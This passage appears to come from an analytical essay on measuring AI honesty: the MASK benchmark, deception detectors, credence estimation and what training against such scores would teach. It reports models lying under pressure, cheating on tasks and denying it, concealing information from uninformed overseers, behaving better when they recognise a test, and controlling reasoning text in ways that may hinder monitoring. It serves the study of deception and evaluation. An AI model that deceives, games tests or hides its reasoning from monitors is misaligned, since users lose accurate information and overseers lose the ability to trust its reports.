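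When a model states too high a figure, it is often unclear whether it has overstated its confidence or is sincerely overconfident. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence, and their stated confidence differed more from those probabilities. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the belt being new but tells the buyer it is 95% sure, and the buyer moves to 0.95. If the assistant's credence is 0.6, its departure from candour is +0.12. If its credence is the stated 0.95, the departure is zero and it has honestly misjudged the strength of the evidence. In both cases, the buyer's error, measured from the file's 0.6, has risen by 0.11.

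## Estimating the benchmarks for real AI systems, and training against them

The worked examples stipulate everyone's credences, but an auditor of a real assistant has to estimate them. In the factored score, (*q* − *c*)(*q* + *c* − 2*T*), the target *T* is not squared, so random errors in *T* average out over many answers, but consistent errors do not. If an expert's estimates of *T* are always 0.1 too low, every answer that moves a buyer from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.04 too high. Random errors in the receiver's credences, *q* and *c*, do not average out because both are squared. Errors in *q* add their variance to the average score and errors in *c* subtract theirs, so the two cancel only if the auditor measures both equally well.

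### Labels, experts and control groups

The truth usually comes from labelled answers. For most questions in the MASK test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the label, and a person searched the web only when the two disagreed. If both models gave the same wrong answer, it could have become the label, although the test's designers reviewed nearly every example by hand. For questions about a battery's next three years, an auditor could run the assistant on files from cars sold three years ago.

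An auditor can estimate the full-information posterior by giving a mechanic the complete file and asking for a probability. A second mechanic's independent estimate would reveal random errors but not a mistake that all mechanics make. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the files themselves, so that the right probability follows from how they made them, but such files may be tidier than real ones.

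The prior comes from a survey before the conversation or from a control group. A survey can make buyers think harder about the battery than they otherwise would, which a control group avoids. With a control group, the auditor has to average the buyers' squared errors, not their credences. Suppose every buyer starts at 0.5, the file supports 0.8, and the answer leaves half of the buyers at 0.4 and half at 1. The squared error starts at 0.09. Using the buyers' average credence of 0.7 would give a score of −0.08, but their average squared error is 0.10, so the true score is +0.01.

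An auditor can estimate the candid answer by giving the same model the same file without the sales instructions, then show that answer to another group of buyers. Making the prompt neutral is difficult. Asad and colleagues used a neutral system prompt that asked models only to arrive at an answer. Their monitor still flagged 8–27% of the answers to MASK questions as deceptive, and 11–57% of those in DeceptionBench, another test, because the scenarios themselves contained pressures and conflicting motives.

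### MASK

The sender's credence is the hardest to estimate. *The MASK Benchmark* measures only which answer a model believes, not how strongly it believes it. Each of its 1,500 examples is about one proposition, such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for example in a press statement, and neutral prompts ask about it directly. Another language model identifies the value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a wrong figure is therefore honest but inaccurate. When the pressure prompt supplies the facts, the test skips the neutral prompts and assumes that the model believes those facts.

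The designers tested 30 models. These four show the range, in percentages of examples:

| Model | Explicitly honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 33.6 |

In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation arises partly because small models have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. Excluding cases without a consistent belief weakens it, and eliminates it on the ten-try measure. The automated scoring agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

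Later scores are hard to compare because researchers count evasions differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 47.6% if only explicitly honest answers count, but 73.4% if every answer except a lie counts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which defines honesty as the share of honest responses, gives about 45% for most of the models it compares and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic counts every answer that doesn't contradict the model's belief. By that measure, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

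Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When steered by a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning identified the claim as false but classed the response as "low-harm".

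That result also shows why MASK measures statements and not the receiver's beliefs. No receiver takes part in the test. If a user asks for a moon-landing conspiracy theory and believes none of it, nobody's credence has changed, but the reply counts as a lie. Conversely, MASK would probably class the battery answer as evasive because it doesn't state whether the battery will last, even though it raised the buyer's credence by 0.2. MASK's designers deliberately excluded omissions from the test.

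MASK can also miss false statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it checks only one proposition per example, while models often lie about something else. In one example, the proposition is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building, and MASK does not count any other falsehood in the reply. When a language model judged the whole transcript instead, it often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. These omissions matter more for identifying individual lies than for comparing models.

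MASK collects most of the data needed to measure how far a reply misleads. An auditor could show the pressured reply to one group of people and the neutral reply to another, and ask both groups how likely the proposition is to be true. The first group's credences would give *q*, and the second group's would give *c* for a candid answer.

### Whether the neutral answer is the model's belief

Measuring how far a sender departed from candour also requires a number for the sender's credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested how stable such numbers are. Across repeats of the same prompt, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. When a model was told that its score would depend on squared error, its probabilities typically differed from the earlier ones by 0.12, with a range from 0.07 for a GPT model on its higher setting to 0.22 for Llama.

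The errors do not cancel in this case, because the same estimate is both the target and the comparison point. The departure is (*q* − *s*)², where *s* is the sender's credence, so a perfectly candid assistant would still appear to depart from candour by about 0.10², or 0.01. Averaging ten repeats would reduce that to 0.001, but it would not remove differences between wordings. Llama's 0.22 would add about 0.05, which is more than the departure of the hedged but long-winded answer about the timing belt. The auditor would also have to decide which wording is neutral.

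Asking a model whether it lied gives mixed results. When the MASK team asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether its previous answer was true, its replies agreed with the test's labels in 83.6% of cases. But Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

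Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, therefore infer belief from a simpler version of the same question. Their prompts list invented people and who can contact whom, and the model has to say whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. A shorter question later in the conversation covers part of the same chain. Suppose a link is missing, and the model says the long chain is complete but correctly says the short part is broken. Wu and colleagues take the second answer as its belief and count the contradiction as deceptive behaviour. They chose this method because psychologists have found that easy questions are more likely to reveal what people believe.

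The paper acknowledges that a contradiction may show only a lack of skill, since a model that can't follow a long chain may guess. Its second score, meant to rule out guessing, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones. A model that is right on 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones scores 0.69, while one that guesses scores zero. For most of the 16 models tested, both scores rose as the chains got longer.

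High scores on both measures are still weak evidence of a motive, because a lack of skill would also raise both. Anyone who skims a long list is more likely to overlook a gap than to imagine one, and will notice the gap in a shorter list. The model's answer to the simpler question may therefore be better evidence of what it could have worked out with more care than of what it believed. If so, the answer is a better guide to the full-information posterior than to the sender's credence.

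Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to any method that reads an earlier belief from a later answer. He told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state every time, and any choice it had made would have been the same. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% probability.

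So asking the assistant later works well for recovering something already in the conversation, such as a capacity reading in the battery file, but is less reliable for an opinion the assistant may never have formed. An auditor should at least ask a separate copy of the assistant that has read the file but not yet answered the buyer. Even then, the question becomes part of what the model responds to.

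A single false answer is also weak evidence of which answer the model favours, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave the models a log with seven warnings, asked whether it had more than five, and measured the probability of each answer before one was chosen. In most of the cases he tested, the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Random sampling is especially likely to distort MASK's ten-try measure, which counts a model as lying if even one of its ten answers is a lie.

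Reading a model's internal activations avoids having to ask it anything. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that these activations affect honesty. Adjusting them raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, with smaller gains on questions about statistics. But making a model more honest doesn't show that we can read a particular credence, such as 0.3, from its activations. Detectors can also fail on new kinds of liar. Asad and colleagues cite work by Cooney and others in which detectors that worked on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie.

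### What a receiver could infer

Another approach is to measure how much a receiver could learn from a model's messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 game. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver wants to guess the number exactly, but the model's payoff is highest if the guess is too high by a fixed amount *b*.

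If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would inflate them. So in the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval the number is in, and each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. When *b* is 0.12, there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the receiver guesses their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, which is halfway between them, so it has no reason to prefer either message. When *b* is 0.01, there are seven intervals.

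Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models and measured their informativeness on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation). They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the averages because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format. For the other models, the results were:

| Sender's bias (*b*) | Models | Crawford–Sobel optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
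| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models mostly stated the number plus their bias. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

Whether the inflated numbers mislead depends on the receiver. With *b* at 0.12, a receiver who knows about the inflation subtracts 0.12 and has no error, while one who takes the number at face value has a squared error of 0.014. The squared error would be 0.035 with the two-interval message and 0.083 with no information. The inflated number helps even the trusting receiver compared with the prior, scoring −0.069, but it scores +0.014 compared with a candid answer.

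Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured only the first kind of receiver, a statistical program fitted to each model's messages. They say the program shows what information the messages contain, not what any particular person would believe. Someone buying one car, for example, has no past messages from which to learn the assistant's habits.

The program also misread some messages in a further condition, where the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The original program read only the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval starting at 0.51 as 0.51. It gave GPT-5.5 an informativeness of 0.170 at *b* = 0.01, and a corrected version gave 0.540. Auditors who use a program or a language model in place of a human receiver also risk blaming the sender for the receiver's misreadings.

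With that hint, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models could evidently be strategically vague, but weren't without the hint. This is only mildly reassuring, because the program undid any constant exaggeration, so a sender lost more by being vague than by revealing the number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

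### Whether the receiver's knowledge matters

Shkolnikov tested directly whether a model's report depends on what its recipient knows. In his scenario, a trading system called Alpha acts on a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, later asks whether it received any non-public information. Amy already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. A denial can mislead her only if she doesn't know.

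On average, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The size of the difference depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions, it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was 8 and 1. The direction was the same every time, so this is direct evidence that a receiver's existing beliefs can affect what a model tells them. The strength of the effect outside this scenario is much less certain.

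It isn't clear that the models were pursuing Alpha's interests. Even when concealment would forfeit the gains, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen under positive framing, although Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. Auditors should specify what the receiver knows, because a test that leaves this out, or that tells the model its user already has the file, could miss concealment that appears with uninformed buyers.

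### What training would teach

If a developer trains a model against an estimated score, what the model learns depends partly on how the developer turns the score into a reward. If the developer rewards every reduction in the receiver's error, using the prior as the comparison point doesn't change which message is best, since the prior is the same whatever the model says. But if the developer penalises positive scores and ignores negative ones, the comparison point becomes a threshold, and all messages that keep the receiver's error below it earn the same reward.

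With the truth as the target, a threshold of this kind favours silence. Suppose the assistant's credence that the battery will last is 0.7, and a buyer at 0.5 would adopt that credence if told it. A candid answer scores +0.24 if the battery fails, so the assistant should expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.24, or about 0.07. Saying nothing, or something too vague to affect the buyer, incurs no penalty. If improvements also earned credit, the candid answer would average −0.04, which is better than the 0 for silence. It is a prediction that penalties alone would make models vague. In Abdulhai and colleagues' training, improvements earned credit and the facts were settled, and the seller apparently became more informative.

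Many tests of factual knowledge reward abstaining in a different way. Anthropic reports results on one that gives a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. A model trained to maximise this score should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and would gain nothing by saying how sure it is. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but their net scores were too close to distinguish. A model with 60 right and 10 wrong answers gets the same score as one with 70 right and 20 wrong, although users who trust the second will form twice as many false beliefs.

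Using the prior as the threshold for a penalty would permit withholding. The commission-earning assistant's remark that the car had started that morning scored −0.09 against the prior, so it would not be penalized. This is also a prediction. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did not withhold much, but nobody had trained them with such a threshold.

Training a model towards an expert's estimate of what the evidence supports would teach it to repeat the expert's errors, as with the medical AI and its panel of doctors. If the expert sees only the evidence the model shows them, Lang and colleagues' result suggests that training could also reward the model for hiding the rest. Their result is theoretical and describes the best-rewarded policy, so it doesn't show how readily today's models would learn to hide evidence.

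Using the sender's credence as the target creates a different problem, because the model being trained also produces the target. Suppose the assistant gives 0.3 when asked neutrally but brings the buyer to 0.7, a departure of +0.16. Training can remove the departure by changing what the assistant tells buyers. It can also do so by changing the neutral answer to 0.7, which would leave the buyer no better off. MASK's exemption for models without a consistent belief would create a third way to improve the score. If a model lies on 40% of the examples and training makes its neutral answers inconsistent on half of those, its lie rate falls to 20% with no change in what it says under pressure.

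Bertomeu and Cheynel rule this out by assumption in their case for heavy penalties on deception. There is some evidence on whether reported beliefs survive training, but none of it comes from training against the reports. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. The model became more willing to defend its deceptive answers, but its reported belief in them did not rise to match. The reports therefore seem fairly robust to training aimed at something else. They seem less robust to training on the falsehoods themselves, as in some of the models that answered falsely after a hidden cue.

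The claim that models would learn to make their beliefs unreadable is still a prediction, but some models can already control the content of their own reasoning text, which is a relevant ability. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at this, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Using a candid answer as the comparison point has the same weakness, and it also depends on the model treating the neutral prompt as an ordinary question. MASK prompts may be easy to recognise as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) chose them to study how models remark on being tested, because they seemed more likely to prompt such remarks than questions from two other tests.

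Researchers have observed that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results come from one task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

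Recognition of tests also seems to be becoming more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

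Neither result concerns neutral questions about belief, so it is still only a prediction that a model would learn to recognise them and adjust its answers. If the model recognised the sales conversation as a test and answered candidly only there, its score would be right for the test but too favourable for real buyers. If it recognised the neutral question and gave the answer it planned to give buyers, the measured departure from candour would fall to zero both in the test and with real buyers. A developer could prevent training from changing the neutral answers by taking them from a copy of the model frozen before training, but the copy would go out of date as the model improved. For example, once the trained assistant had learned to discount readings taken on cold mornings, its better answers about batteries would differ from the copy's and be scored as departures from candour.
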